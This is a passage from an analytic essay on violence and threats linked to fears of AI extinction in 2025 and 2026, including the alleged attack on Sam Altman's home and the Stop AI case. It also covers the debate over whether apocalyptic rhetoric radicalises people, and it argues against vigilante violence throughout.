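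Killing a researcher would probably achieve little in any case. MIRI estimates that thousands of others could do the same work, and a company that lost its chief executive would appoint another. An attacker might also kill someone like Hubinger, whose job is to make AI safe.

Violence would also hurt the campaign against superintelligence. In April 2026, somebody attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she was answering questions about the attack when she landed.

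### Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes

In a March 2023 article in TIME magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) quoted the phrase without explaining that he was describing how states should enforce an international agreement. He has since said that he opposes violence by individuals.

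The distinction matters because a state enforcing a treaty can publish the rules, gather evidence, warn the offender and try sanctions first. It also has to answer to other governments, whereas a lone attacker makes the rules, decides who has broken them and carries out the punishment.

But Yudkowsky's proposal was more aggressive than ordinary treaty enforcement, because it covered countries that had never joined the agreement and so would be breaking no promise. International law generally allows force only in self-defence or with the approval of the UN Security Council. He also accepted some risk of nuclear war. If a strike had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, the expected death toll from that war would be 10 million, not counting anyone killed in the strike itself. To save more lives than that in expectation, the strike would have to cut the risk of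 extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point.

### The attacks and threats of 2025 and 2026

The first serious alarm concerned Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area that blockades the offices of AI companies. He and Guido Reichstadter started the group in 2024, after PauseAI rejected their plans to break the law in protests. In a press release for his trial over blocking OpenAI's doors, Kirchner said that letting the company build superintelligence was equivalent to allowing the murder of everyone on Earth.

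According to a Stop AI statement reproduced in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, in November 2025 he assaulted a member who had refused to give him access to the group's money, and he renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him and told the police it feared for AI developers. On 21 November, members found his home unlocked and empty. Callers told police that he had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices, and the company locked them down. He missed a court hearing that day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. There is no report that he attacked anybody at OpenAI, and he was still missing in July 2026.

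Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home on 10 April 2026. It set fire to a gate but injured nobody. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters with kerosene and threatened to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. Prosecutors also say he was carrying a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction" and encouraged others to pursue named targets, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).

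Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, and also faces federal charges. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, told AP that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, and she blamed a mental health crisis (*Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The FBI has called the attack planned and targeted. A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

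Within 48 hours of the firebombing, police arrested two other people on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house. Transformer reports that they had no known connection to Moreno-Gama and that police released them while the investigation continued. Five days after the firebombing, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed" and that he had to warn someone. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, found records of several other threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

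Some attacks have had nothing to do with superintelligence. On 6 April, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

McCabe's *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026) is a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. McCabe classes the attacks on Gibson's and Altman's homes as terrorism, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), but finds no organisation behind them and no sign of a coordinated campaign. Neither attack killed anyone. McCabe recommends that the authorities watch for copycat methods and open support for violence, without treating peaceful opposition to AI as a sign of radicalisation.

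### Whether talk of extinction is to blame

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack on Altman's home and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server over two years and that none explicitly called for violence, though one read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting after he was told it would.

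Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and longtime critic of the camp, thinks these condemnations are not enough. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even if nobody calls for violence. Her Techdirt article gives examples of much harsher language. In September 2024, Reichstadter wrote that if society took precautions against AGI developers in proportion to the danger, many of them "would have a bullet put through their head". The podcast host John Sherman said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. The Center for AI Safety, which had hired him a little over two weeks earlier, parted ways with him over the remark, and he later said he regretted making it.

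Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring the concerns of peaceful groups can breed resentment. At an event covered by The National, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada put some of the blame on technology executives. He argued that their talk of an unstoppable technology that will change everything can make vulnerable people desperate.

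Transformer points out that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives that we might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because someone who expects to die within a few years may feel more desperate than someone worried about the end of the century. It is also hard to tell who is responsible for the worst language online. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, the journalist Taylor Lorenz and the industry critic Tyler Johnston linked an account called "John Doomer" to Build American AI, a group that campaigns for the AI industry. Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, the account answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle.

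Weiss-Blatt is right that a speaker can encourage violence without asking for it, but her argument applies better to some statements than others. Hubinger's estimate that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone is a claim about risk, and if he believes it, the public has good reason to want to hear it. Kirchner said he wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. That accusation casts them as attackers, which invites the self-defence argument that fails in Dyson's case. Campaigners can avoid such accusations and still say how dangerous they think AI is. Valerie Sizemore, a current leader of Stop AI, told Goldman that nonviolent organising had become more important since the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".
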